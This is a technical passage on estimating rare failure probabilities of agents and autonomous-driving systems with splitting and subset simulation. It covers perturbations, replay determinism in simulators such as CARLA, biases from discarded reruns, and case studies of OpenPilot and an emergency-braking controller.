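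In this example, making the kick ten times smaller delays separation by only about 1.2 seconds. The analyst can therefore often use a very small kick in a long episode, but if failure occurs immediately after the level is reached, even the largest acceptable kick may be too small to separate the copies in time. The perturbation in the heat-wave study has to grow about 13,000-fold to become as large as the quantities it disturbs. That growth can happen within a season-long heat wave but may take longer than a passing rainstorm lasts.

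The formula is only a first estimate, because exponential growth slows as the copies move apart. The Lyapunov exponent also describes the whole system, while how quickly the copies separate depends on which quantity the analyst measures. In Finkel and O'Gorman's atmosphere model, for example, temperature took longer to diverge than rainfall.

Measuring the separation directly is more reliable. Finkel and O'Gorman took 20 states from a long simulation, started 12 copies of each with different random numbers, and followed them for 50 days. The typical distance between copies reached two-thirds of its final value after 9.3 days for rainfall and 14.9 days for temperature. At the final value, the copies are no more alike than unrelated states. An analyst testing a robot could do the same with a few dozen snapshots before choosing any levels.

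### Branching before the level

If copies separate too slowly, the program can start them earlier. Finkel and O'Gorman (2024), in *Bringing statistics to storylines*, developed this approach on a version of Lorenz '96 with 40 variables arranged in a ring and adjustable noise. Their rare event was a brief burst of energy at one point on the ring as a wave passes. With strong noise, ordinary adaptive splitting worked well. With the weakest noise they tried, each copy repeated its parent's peak almost exactly, and individual runs barely improved on their starting episodes.

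In their modified method, a copy branches from its parent some time before the parent crossed the level. This gives the copy more time to diverge, but it may never reach the level. The 2024 version discards such a copy and counts its parent twice, while the 2025 version keeps making copies until enough of them reach the level or the budget runs out.

The best lead time was zero for the strongest noise, then 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 time units as the noise weakened, where one time unit corresponds to about five days of weather. A shorter lead produced near-duplicates, and a longer one wasted more copies. At the best settings, the method was about ten times as efficient as ordinary simulation. Without noise, branching earlier does not help unless the copy is also perturbed.

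In the atmosphere model, the best lead was 10 days for daily rainfall and 12 days for temperature. A run totalling about 19 simulated years gave good estimates for rainfall events that recur every 19 to 100 years, and for temperature events that recur as rarely as every 150 years. For more frequent events, it was less precise than 19 years of ordinary simulation. The model's random disturbances increased extreme rainfall and lowered average temperatures, so Finkel and O'Gorman kept them near the greatest strength that did not distort the model's statistics too severely. Their estimates describe the model with this noise included.

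Finkel and O'Gorman describe their estimator as unbiased, but the theorem of Bréhier and colleagues does not cover it. The theorem applies only if no choice depends on what an episode does later, and in Finkel and O'Gorman's method the branching time depends on when the parent will cross the level.

For example, suppose an episode consists of two coin tosses and crosses the level at its first heads. Two-thirds of the episodes that cross do so on the first toss. Each copy branches just before its parent's crossing and redraws that toss and any later one. A parent that crossed on the first toss can have a copy that crosses on the second, but not the reverse. If a failed copy is replaced by its parent, only half of the new population crosses on the first toss. If early crossings are more dangerous, the estimate will be too low.

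Any such bias was probably small in the atmosphere model, where the median of 48 runs was generally very close to the reference. An analyst can avoid the bias by branching at a fixed time, or when the score first passes a lower threshold, while still rejecting copies that miss the level. A lower threshold does not help with rainfall, which rises from zero to its peak faster than copies can separate. The standard alternative is a score that gives earlier warning, ideally the probability of failure given the current state, but learning that probability may take as much simulation as using it saves.

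### Why kicks can fail in agent tests

The climate results depend on chaos to separate the copies and on smooth statistics to keep the error small. A walking robot with many contacts may be chaotic, but a good controller counteracts the chaos. If a lane-keeping system halves any deviation from its path every half second, a perturbation of 1 millimetre shrinks to about 1 micrometre after 5 seconds. The copies therefore converge, and branching earlier makes them more alike.

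Some systems are chaotic in some regions and regular in others. Giardina and colleagues point out that a trajectory starting in a regular region may never enter a chaotic one, so the results depend strongly on where it starts. They add weak noise so that trajectories can cross between the regions. This helps explore everything the system can do, but it could badly distort a failure probability if the real agent always starts in the regular region and failures occur only in the chaotic one.

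Sharp thresholds undermine the argument about small errors. Suppose a car always stops before it reaches a pedestrian, and the final gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 metre. The true failure probability is zero. If the program shifts each car's final position by a random amount with standard deviation 1 millimetre, about 4 in 10,000 cars will hit the pedestrian. The error is of the order of the perturbation, as in the climate argument, but it is 400 times a failure probability of one in a million. Keeping the probability of these false collisions below 10⁻⁷ would require a standard deviation smaller than about 0.25 micrometres.

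Repeating the estimate with weaker noise would expose this error, because halving the kick halves the number of false collisions. This check is less informative with a stable controller, where the estimates may agree at every noise level simply because the kicks have no effect.

A policy that takes the highest-valued action adds more thresholds. A small change in its observations can switch its action, for example from braking to steering, but only when the two actions are nearly tied. Perturbations can also create states that the simulator would never reach, such as a robot's foot inside the floor. Wouters and Bouchet suggest perturbing a slightly earlier state and running the simulation forward from there, so that the trajectory can return to its normal range.

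It may be impossible to perturb the state of an Atari game only slightly. Machado and colleagues treat the console's 1,024 bits of memory as the game's true state, so the smallest possible change is to flip one bit, which might move an object or change the number of lives left.

### Adding noise to the policy

Making the agent itself random causes the copies to diverge. At each step, the common ε-greedy method has a small probability ε of replacing the chosen action with a random one. The estimate then describes an agent that sometimes acts at random, which is not the agent developers will deploy if they run the policy greedily, meaning that it always takes its highest-valued action.

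Suppose the greedy agent fails once in a million episodes of 500 steps. With ε = 0.01, an episode contains five random actions on average. If one random action in a thousand causes a failure, the noisy agent fails in about 0.5% of episodes, 5,000 times as often as the greedy one. Keeping the added failure probability below 10⁻⁷ would require ε below 2 × 10⁻⁷. A copy with 250 steps left would then have at most a 0.005% chance of acting differently from its parent, which is too low for the noise to be useful for splitting.

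Reweighting the episodes cannot correct the estimate. The greedy agent always takes its preferred action, so every episode in which the noise changed an action should get a weight of zero. Only the unchanged episodes remain, and they are copies of their parents.

Noise may make an agent look either more or less dangerous than it is. Machado and colleagues note that random actions can seriously interfere with a policy in games such as *Q\*bert*, where one wrong move can send the player off a pyramid. But they also report that ε-greedy policies tend to score better than greedy ones in Atari games.

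If the deployed agent samples its actions, as many language models do, the test should use the same sampling rule, including any setting that makes unlikely actions more or less frequent. The copies can then legitimately diverge. Turning sampling off to make episodes repeatable would change the agent, as would adding noise to a greedy one.

### Sticky actions as part of the environment

The Atari interface's default 25% chance of repeating the previous action comes from Machado and colleagues, who call it sticky actions. They introduced it to distinguish agents that respond to the game from agents that memorise a sequence of moves. They compared DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen, with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence and repeats it. Each learned in the deterministic games and, separately, with sticky actions. The table gives average scores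 near the end of training:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score in every game in the sticky version, which is plainly a different problem for it. DQN's average scores changed little, but its rare failures may not be equally common in both versions. The frequency of something that happens once in a million games can change a lot with little effect on the average score.

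Sticky actions therefore work well as a declared part of the environment, but not as a numerical aid that an analyst switches on to separate copies and then ignores. The program has to use them in every episode from the first step, and the result is the failure probability with 25% sticky actions. The analyst then needs no argument about vanishing noise to justify splitting, because copies and originals follow the same rules. The snapshot must include the last action the environment carried out, because the next step may repeat it.

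Only some of the other ways of randomising Atari games help with branching. Idle steps at the start and starting positions taken from human play leave the rest of the game deterministic, so copies made later still repeat their parents. Holding each action for a random number of frames introduces new randomness throughout the episode, but the agent cannot react until the action ends. With sticky actions, it can choose a new action at any step. In *Q\*bert*, for example, it can release the joystick before the player lands on an edge, and the release will probably take effect in time.

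For a robot or a car, the equivalent is a disturbance the real system will meet, such as variable actuator delay, wind or sensor error, at a strength measured on real equipment. Innes and Ramamoorthy's perception model, fitted to real lidar data, is an example. Its noise lets the copies diverge, and the failure probability being estimated should also include the effect of that noise.

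## Replaying an episode and the determinism it needs

An analyst who cannot take a snapshot can often return to the same moment by replay, rerunning the episode from its start with the same seeds and actions. The program logs the starting conditions, the seeds, the agent's actions and the step at which the episode crossed the level. To make a copy, it resets the simulator to the logged starting conditions and seeds, repeats the logged actions up to the crossing, and then switches to new random numbers.

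Replay restores hidden state even if nobody knows it exists. Repeating the same events recreates a latched fault, a half-full delay buffer and the contact information that PhysX cannot save. Replay also suits adaptive levels, because the program can use a log to return to any step after the episodes have ended.

Replaying an episode requires a simulator that is reproducible up to the crossing and accepts new random numbers there. A simulator that can be seeded only at the start can return to the crossing, but it will then repeat what followed the first time.

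During the rerun, the program can either run the policy again or feed its logged actions to the simulator. Using the logged actions saves the compute needed to run the policy, and it prevents small variations in the policy's output, which are common with language models, from changing the rerun. A policy with memory must still process the earlier observations to rebuild that memory.

### Simulators that take a seed at every step

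Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. They received it as a compiled program that kept hidden state between calls, so they could not save its state. They controlled the simulation through three functions instead:

- `Initialize` resets the simulator to a fixed starting state.
- `Step` takes a seed, uses it to set the random number generator, and advances the simulation by one step. It returns the likelihood of that step, whether a failure has occurred, and a miss distance that measures how close the episode is to failure.
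- `IsTerminal` reports whether the episode has ended.

The calling program has no direct access to the simulator's state, so it identifies each state by the list of seeds that leads there and returns to it by replaying the list. To branch at step t, a splitting program would replay the first t seeds and then supply new ones. Seeds drawn uniformly at random produce disturbances with the simulator's own probabilities, so the continuation has the same probability distribution as in the original episode. The program could use the miss distance as the score.

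Replaying an episode from its seed works only if every random process in the simulator uses the generator that the seed controls. If they all do, setting one seed is much easier than collecting the separate state of every component in a large simulator.

Lee and colleagues' method searches for the most likely path to a failure. It favours seeds that have already led to high rewards, so the share of its runs that fail does not estimate the failure probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability as separate tasks. The probability of the most likely path can be far below the total failure probability. For example, if one path to failure has probability 10⁻⁷ and a thousand others have probability 10⁻⁹ each, the most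 likely path accounts for only 9% of the total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

### Go-Explore's ways of returning

Go-Explore is a family of algorithms for games in which rewards are rare. The program keeps an archive of game states, returns to a promising one, and explores from there with random actions (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, *Go-Explore*, 2019). The Atari games were deterministic during the search, so the program could return either by replaying the logged actions or by restoring the emulator's state.

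They chose to restore the state, and also calculated how many frames replay would have needed. In the version that used some knowledge of the game, the search simulated 58 million frames on average to solve the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Replay would have taken 1.5 billion, about 26 times as many. For the 12% of runs that solved level 11, the figures were 582 million and 151 billion, a factor of about 260. Each exploration lasted at most 400 frames, while the return to a saved state grew longer as the search advanced. If the return takes a steps and the continuation takes c, replay simulates (a + c)/c times as many steps as restoring a snapshot does.

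In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) added another way to return, by training a policy to steer the agent to a chosen state. This works when a game varies from run to run, but it does not suit splitting, because the agent reaches a similar state by a different route and under a different policy. The hidden state may therefore differ, and the arrivals may not occur in their natural proportions. *First return, then explore* also states that the inner state of any simulator can be saved and restored. This is nearly true in principle, since a program's entire memory can be copied, but the ACAS X program that Lee and colleagues used had no function for saving and restoring its state.

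Go-Explore was not designed to estimate probabilities. It favors states it has rarely visited, keeps only the best trajectory to each group of similar states, and explores with random actions instead of the policy under test.

### The cost of starting from the beginning

Suppose that a full episode has T steps, that episodes reach the m levels at evenly spaced times, and that each stage runs N continuations of T/m steps. With snapshots, a stage costs NT/m steps and all m stages together cost NT. With replay, every run in stage k starts from the beginning and covers kT/m steps. The total is

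N × (T/m) × (1 + 2 + … + m) = NT(m + 1)/2.

For six levels, replay therefore takes 3.5 times as many steps as snapshots. In the one-in-a-million example, running 5,400 continuations per level with replay takes as many steps as 18,900 full episodes, compared with 5,400 for snapshots. Crude Monte Carlo needs 100 million episodes, so replay still reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 5,300.

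Replay also limits how many levels are worth using. Adding levels shortens the continuations, which keeps reducing the number of simulated steps with snapshots, but with replay the longer reruns eventually cancel this gain. For the same probability and a 10% error, replay needs the least simulation with nine or ten levels, about 16,400 full episodes. Using seven to thirteen levels requires at most 6% more.

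In the adaptive version, each copy runs to the end of the episode. With replay, a copy made at step t takes T steps instead of T − t, which is four times as many if the crossing comes three-quarters of the way through. The 20,500 partial episodes calculated earlier for the version that discards one at a time would become 20,500 full episodes, and crude Monte Carlo would still take almost 5,000 times as many.

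Combining the two methods can take less computation. If the simulator can save its state correctly only when no bodies are touching, the program can take snapshots at those moments and replay from the latest one before the crossing. With a usable snapshot every 50 steps, the rerun before each branching point averages about 25 steps. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) use a related shortcut in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* when searching for the shortest test that still reproduces a failure. They look for stable states of the simulated environment from which a shorter test can begin.

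### Why the same seed can give a different run

Computers round most fractions, so the order of additions can change the last digit of a sum. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2022) points out that rounding alone does not make a program unrepeatable, because the same operations in the same order produce the same errors. But the order may change between runs if threads finish in a different sequence or a GPU schedules its work differently. A different compiler setting can also change the result.

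A parallel physics engine can avoid this problem. According to Rapier's *Determinism*, the engine's parallel solver gives the same results as its sequential one, whatever the number of threads. By default, Rapier guarantees identical results only on the same machine with the same engine and compiler versions, but an optional mode extends this to different computers. Bodies must also be added and removed in the same order. Reusing one scene for many episodes may break this condition, so building a new scene for each replay is safer.

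Isaac Lab's same-hardware guarantee covers rigid bodies and jointed robots, but not cloth or other soft bodies. Even with rigid bodies, changing physical parameters during a run may alter the order of operations on the GPU. The documentation strongly advises randomising surface materials only before the first step. A test in which the road becomes slippery halfway through might therefore not replay exactly. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) gives the same warning about Isaac Gym, an earlier NVIDIA simulator.

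These guarantees matter when a cluster contains several kinds of GPU, because a replay must run on the same kind as the original. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) audited Isaac Sim 5.1 on one GPU type and found it deterministic to the last bit. The paper never combines results from different simulator versions.

Game engines add another source of variation, since many let the length of a time step depend on how long the previous frame took to compute. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared should stop after 25 metres. A simple program that updates the car's position before its speed at each step stops it after 25.5 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds, and after 25.2 metres with steps of 0.02 seconds. A change in frame rate alone can therefore shift the stopping point by 30 centimetres.

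The software under test may also behave differently from run to run. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 30 repeats of one driving simulation with identical parameters. The results differed even without sensor noise, partly because the solver in the car's motion controller is not deterministic. Removing the noise reduced the standard deviation by a factor of 2.8, so about an eighth of the variance came from other causes.

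Some simulators contain randomness that the user's seed does not control. In the Bullet tasks of *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the supplied seeds do not reproduce the starting states, so a replay would differ from the first step. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) describes pedestrian movement in CARLA as completely random even with a fixed seed.

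Developers can remove much of this variation. Valle and colleagues tested a wheeled robot in the robot simulator Gazebo, where physics calculations, event scheduling, image processing and message delays all made runs differ. *GzDRL* (2026) makes Gazebo's state transitions deterministic. Five training runs with the same seed, each in a separate process, had learning curves that coincided over 500,000 steps, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely. Training tends to amplify small differences, so the matching curves are good evidence of reproducibility, although they come from a single hovering task without randomised physics.

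### A thousand repeats in CARLA

Chance and colleagues measured how much repeated runs of the same scenario differ in CARLA. They used version 0.9.6 with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds and made the simulator wait for its external controllers. Their six scenarios, all at a T-junction, involved two cars, two cars with a pedestrian, or pedestrians alone, each with and without a collision. The vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints. They ran each scenario 1,000 times and recorded positions every 0.1 seconds. They also ran other programs at the same time to load the processor and the GPU to various levels, up to 95%.

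Their measure was the standard deviation of an actor's position across the repeats, at whichever moment and for whichever actor it was largest. They set a tolerance of 1 centimetre, and found the following:

- With pedestrians alone, the deviation stayed below a trillionth of a metre at every load, even after a collision.
- Without collisions, scenarios with cars exceeded the tolerance only above about 75% load.
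- After collisions involving cars, the deviation exceeded the tolerance at every load. The largest value in the study was 59 centimetres.
- With data from after collisions and from loads above 75% removed, the largest value was 0.98 centimetres.

In one scenario, a car hit a pedestrian, and an uninvolved second car began to deviate about five seconds later. A collision can therefore disrupt the replay of actors elsewhere in the scene. Raising the simulator's processor priority reduced the variation under load but did not eliminate it, and the engine settings intended to improve determinism made no significant difference.

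The 0.98 centimetres is a standard deviation over 1,000 runs, so it can be small even when a few runs deviate widely. A single run that ended 31 centimetres away from 999 identical ones would be enough to produce it. The same group saw this pattern in an early trial, where the deviation was about 10⁻¹³ centimetres in 997 of 1,000 runs and more than 10 centimetres in the other three. At that rate, someone who checked only 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of seeing no large deviation.

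Whether replay works for splitting depends largely on whether anything collides before the failure. If the failure is a collision and the episode ends there, every branching point comes before any collision, and almost all replays should succeed on a lightly loaded machine. If a car can scrape a barrier and drive on, many of the most interesting episodes may not replay. The study also didn't include a driving agent, which could add more variation.

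The problem persists in later work. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed. The runs matched exactly until a collision but produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions.

Other studies cover whole test suites. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated flaky tests, which give different results when repeated. Valle and colleagues report that up to 74% of the tests were flaky in some setups. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found about a third of the scenarios they ran in CARLA potentially flaky.

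### When unseeded noise does no harm

Splitting with complete snapshots does not need a reproducible simulator (see the first section), provided that the unseeded noise is independent across copies and follows the same probabilities throughout. Bulat and colleagues treat CARLA's noise this way, counting each run as an independent draw even when the seed is fixed. The analyst loses only the ability to rerun a failure and inspect it, so the program should record the details when the failure first occurs.

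Replay can tolerate tiny differences only for a while. In the chaotic robot of the previous section, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁵ metres takes about 15 seconds to grow to 1 centimetre, so a five-second episode would replay almost perfectly, but a one-minute episode might end quite differently.

Once a rerun differs enough from its parent, it may miss the level that the parent crossed. The program then has no state to branch from, and the estimate depends on what the program does next.

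### The bias from discarded replays

Suppose that in half the episodes that cross a level, the car is approaching too fast, and these episodes always replay correctly. In the other half, the car has scraped a barrier, and because the physics diverges after contact, a rerun crosses the level only 20% of the time. From the level, the fast cars reach the next one with probability 0.02 and the scraped cars with probability 0.3, so the true average is 0.16.

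| What the program does when a rerun misses the level | Measured chance of reaching the next level | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the rerun until it crosses | 0.16 | correct |
| Gives up after three attempts and drops the copy | 0.112 | 1.4 times too low |
| Drops the copy at once | 0.067 | 2.4 times too low |
| Counts the copy as having fallen short of the next level | 0.04 | 4 times too low |

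Dropping failed reruns removes mostly scraped cars, so their share falls from a half to a sixth. If this happened at all five branching levels of a six-level run, the final estimate would be about 80 times too low. Dropping failed reruns can also make the estimate too high. If the fast cars had the 0.3 chance and the scraped cars the 0.02, it would give 0.25 instead of 0.16.

Repeating the rerun gives the right answer for a simple reason. Let s be an episode's seeds, u its unseeded noise, and c(s) the chance that an episode with seeds s crosses the level. Seeds appear among the crossings in proportion to P(s)c(s). Dropping failed reruns multiplies this by c(s) a second time, which favours seeds that cross reliably. Repeating until the rerun crosses leaves the mix of seeds unchanged and draws new noise from the correct distribution:

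P(s | cross) × P(u | s, cross) = P(s, u | cross).

With fixed levels, each attempt must use the parent's entire list of seeds, including those from after the parent's crossing if the attempt has not yet crossed. The copy then branches at its own first crossing, which may come at a different step from the parent's. The program must also keep retrying until an attempt succeeds, since any limit on the number of attempts brings back part of the bias.

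This remedy may take thousands of attempts for an episode that crossed by a fluke, because seeds with crossing chance c(s) need 1/c(s) attempts on average. If the noise gives every list of seeds some chance of crossing, the average number of attempts over all crossings is exactly 1/P(cross), the same as the average number of new episodes needed to get one crossing without replay. At the fifth level of the one-in-a-million example, that is 100,000 attempts per copy. Replay then saves no work over crude Monte Carlo, so it is practical only when nearly all reruns succeed.

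Discarding flaky tests is nevertheless common in simulation testing. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of the driving tests were flaky and that the researchers left them out of their dataset. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that very few other remedies exist. Leaving out a few per cent may do little harm when training a program to select tests. It is riskier when estimating the probability of a rare failure, because the tests whose verdicts change are probably close to the boundary between passing and failing.

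Discarding parents whose replays do not match introduces no bias if the mismatch is unrelated to what happens in the episode. A hardware fault that spoils three replays in 1,000 at random removes the same share of safe and dangerous episodes, on average. CARLA's mismatches follow collisions, so discarding those parents may bias the estimate. An analyst can check for bias by comparing the discarded parents with the rest, for example on their speed at the crossing or whether there had been any contact.

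### Noise that depends on the machine's load

Even a complete snapshot does not help if the noise changes with the number of programs running, because the copies then continue under different probabilities from the original episodes.

Suppose a car's planner must deliver a new plan every 50 milliseconds, and a failure requires two missed deadlines in a row. The planner misses one deadline in 10,000 on a quiet machine and one in 200 on a busy one. If the misses are independent, the chance of two in a row rises from 10⁻⁸ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 2,500. An analyst who ran more copies at once to finish sooner would get a much higher estimate of the failure probability.

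The load can also change within a run of the algorithm. An adaptive program that discards one episode at a time may run its first few hundred episodes in parallel, keeping the machine busy, and then run each replacement alone while the machine is mostly idle. With fixed levels, the last continuations of every stage run while most of the processor is idle. Slow episodes are more likely to be among these, so the change in load affects some kinds of episode more than others.

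A sudden rise in load also affects every copy running at that moment. If a backup job slows the machine for a minute, those copies may all fail together. Like copies that share random numbers, they provide less information than independent copies.

If the simulator waits for the agent before each step, the agent no longer misses deadlines. Other effects of load may remain, since Chance and colleagues ran CARLA this way and still found more variation on a busy machine. Waiting also removes a real cause of failure if the deployed car can miss deadlines. In that case, the analyst can measure the delays on the car's own computer and have the simulator draw them from a seeded generator. The delays then become part of the declared randomness, and the estimate no longer depends on the test machine's speed.

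If some effect of load remains, the program should keep the load constant across all stages, well below the point at which the variation grows. When few copies are left, it can start filler runs to maintain the load and discard the results of those runs. To check for an effect, the analyst can run the first stage at two loads, such as 8 and 64 simultaneous episodes, and compare the fraction that reaches the first level. By the formula for the acceptance test, detecting a rise in this fraction from 0.1 to 0.12 takes about 3,800 episodes at each load.

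## When an episode cannot be branched midway

Replay works only if the simulator accepts new random numbers at the crossing. Many simulators take all their settings before an episode starts and return nothing until it ends. Corso and colleagues distinguish algorithms that need only a function from a complete list of disturbances x to a trajectory s, s = f(x), from algorithms that must also simulate one step from a chosen state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ). Branching needs this single-step access. Without it, the choice of methods depends on how much of x the tester can set.

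### What the tester can set

The last column gives the cost of estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with a 10% relative error:

| The tester can set | Remaining estimator | Correct on average? | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every random input | Splitting over whole episodes | Yes with fixed levels, nearly so with adaptive ones | About 385,000 in favourable cases |
| One seed per episode | Crude Monte Carlo | Yes | 100 million |
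| Only the starting conditions | Importance sampling over starts | Yes, if it can draw every start that might fail | From about 100,000 to 100 million, depending on how much the start matters |
| Nothing | Crude Monte Carlo, or an upper bound if nothing fails | Yes | 100 million, or 3 million without a failure for the bound |

When a simulator takes a new seed at every step, as the aircraft simulator of Lee and colleagues does, the tester controls every random input and can change one seed without changing the others.

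Testers can sometimes add an input that they control from outside the software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats a truck's driving software as a black box and adds noise to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, without modifying the planner. This gives testers full control over the episode only if nothing else in the test is random.

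### Splitting over whole episodes

López and Azarbahram describe each simulated trajectory as the result of a starting condition and one draw of all the outside randomness. If the tester can set both, the episode is a fixed function of a random vector X, and the failure probability is

p = P(S(X) > L),

where S(X) is the highest score in the episode that X produces and L is the failure threshold. Splitting can then work on vectors instead of partial episodes. Au and Beck introduced this method in 2001, for engineering reliability, and called it subset simulation. The loop runs as follows:

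1. Draw N input vectors, run a complete episode with each, and record its highest score.
2. Set a level that a chosen share of the episodes exceed, such as a tenth, and multiply the estimate by that share.
3. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N vectors again.
4. Change each copy's inputs slightly and rerun the whole episode. If the score is still above the level, keep the new vector. Otherwise return to the old vector and its old score. Repeat this several times.
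5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the level reaches the failure threshold.

The small changes in step 4 replace the fresh random numbers of ordinary branching. They must preserve the distribution of the inputs, which means that, if the program drew a vector at random and then changed it, the result would have the same distribution as a new draw. For inputs with a standard normal distribution, Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, uses

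x′ = (x + σW)/√(1 + σ²),

where W is a new standard normal vector and σ sets the size of the change. Other inputs can be calculated from normal ones, so the same formula serves for them too.

The division keeps the variance at 1. Without it, each change with σ = 0.3 would add 0.09 to the variance. After 20 changes, a simulated gust would typically be 1.7 times as strong as under the wind model, so the estimate would apply to windier conditions.

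This change is also reversible, meaning that drawing x and moving to x′ is exactly as likely as drawing x′ and moving to x. Rejecting every move that falls below the level therefore leaves the distribution above the level unchanged. Each copy starts with the right distribution because its parent had it, so the moves only have to make the copies differ. With σ = 0.3, the new inputs have a correlation of 0.96 with the old ones, and even after 20 accepted moves in a row the correlation is still 0.42.

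With fixed levels, the estimate is correct on average however many moves the program makes. If the program rejected every move, the copies would stay identical and the result would be the crude Monte Carlo estimate from the first N episodes. Walter notes that setting a level at a quantile of the current scores biases the estimate, but Cérou and Guyader prove that the estimate converges to the true value as N grows. They also show that, for large N, it is as precise as the estimate from fixed levels in the best positions.

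### What the extra episodes cost

The version that replaces one vector at a time needs about 1,390 vectors and 19,200 replacements for the one-in-a-million example. Walter makes 20 moves per replacement, and each move runs a complete episode, so the total is about 385,000 episodes. Branching needs about 20,500 partial episodes. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) measures computation in simulator time steps rather than episodes, which would usually make the gap wider.

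The original form of subset simulation needs fewer episodes per sample, because each survivor starts a chain of moves and every vector in the chain counts as a sample, even though neighbouring vectors are correlated. For six levels, each with probability 0.1, the relative variance is about 54(1 + γ)/N, where γ measures that correlation. If γ is 3, reaching a 10% relative error takes 21,600 vectors per level and about 119,000 episodes in total.

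Whether the method beats crude Monte Carlo depends on how rare the failure is. If T is the number of moves per replacement, Walter's formulas imply that, for the same number of episodes, splitting reduces the variance by a factor of about

1/(p × T × (ln p)²).

With T = 20, this factor is 262 for p = 10⁻⁶, about 6 for p = 10⁻⁴, and 1.05 for p = 10⁻³. So splitting over whole episodes is pointless for failures more common than about one in a thousand, unless fewer moves are enough.

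### A test of OpenPilot

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied the method to OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. Each episode ran in CARLA for at most 10 seconds, with OpenPilot's car and five other vehicles on a road about a kilometre long. The input vector had 426 numbers: four described the weather, 18 gave the starting positions and speeds of the six vehicles, and 404 were weights in the neural network that drove the other five. The program drew all 426 before the episode began.

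Each run returned one number, the shortest time to collision at any moment, assuming the vehicles kept their current velocities. An episode failed if that number fell below 0.1 seconds.

OpenPilot's components exchange messages without waiting for one another, so their order of execution can vary from run to run. Norden and colleagues forced the control components to run in sequence, replaced the real-time clock with the simulator's, and moved the fastest control loop into the simulator. These changes brought each episode closer to a deterministic function of its inputs, but they also made the tested software slightly different from the software in the cars. The test also lacked the radar that most of those cars use.

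Norden and colleagues ran the algorithm seven times, starting with 450 vectors each time, and ran crude Monte Carlo with the same number of episodes. At the failure threshold, splitting reduced the variance by a factor of up to 10. Crude Monte Carlo was more efficient for events more common than about one in a thousand. Both results are close to what the formula gives with 20 moves, although they may have used a different number.

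Their estimate was about one failure in 10,000 episodes, or one per 1,250 miles. At that rate, the crude reference of about 160,000 episodes would contain only about 16 failures, giving it a relative error of about 25%. The tenfold gain is also uncertain because it relies on a variance measured from seven runs. If the estimates are normally distributed, the true factor could be anywhere from about 2 to 24.

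The paper's claim of needing a hundred times fewer simulations than standard methods comes from an additional step, in which Norden and colleagues trained a generative model on the failures found by splitting and used it for importance sampling. This reduced the variance by about two orders of magnitude, even after they gave crude Monte Carlo extra episodes to match the computation used by the splitting runs. The reweighted estimate is still correct on average, but if splitting has missed a type of failure, the model will seldom produce it. Most repetitions would then give similar estimates that are too low, as in the two-route example of Bréhier and colleagues.

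### Later tests with whole-episode inputs

Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (*Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, 2025) tested a cruise controller with emergency braking against cars that cut in front of it. They described each cut-in with 15 numbers and fitted the distribution of these numbers to 12,443 recorded cases. The complete controller failed so rarely that a crude reference estimate would have needed billions of episodes, so they limited its view to 30 metres. The score combined how hard the car had to brake with the speed of any collision.

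They made 36 runs, averaging about 96,000 episodes each, and compared them with 193 million crude episodes:

| Injury | Splitting, mean | Standard deviation between runs | Crude Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or worse | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Critical or worse | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The splitting estimates are 3.2 and 4.2 times too high, and the runs agree far too closely for chance to explain the error. Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that the curves that convert collision speed into injury risk may be the cause, because splitting reaches very fast collisions that the crude sample lacks, but those collisions are too rare to explain the error. None of the 193 million crude episodes reached the collision speed at which splitting stopped, so at 95% confidence such collisions have a probability below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is about a hundredth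 of the gap between the splitting and crude estimates for critical injuries.

An error in the moves or the weights would fit the pattern better. The printed weights are based on 10% of the episodes passing each level, but only 5% passed the first. If the program also used 10%, this alone would double the estimate.

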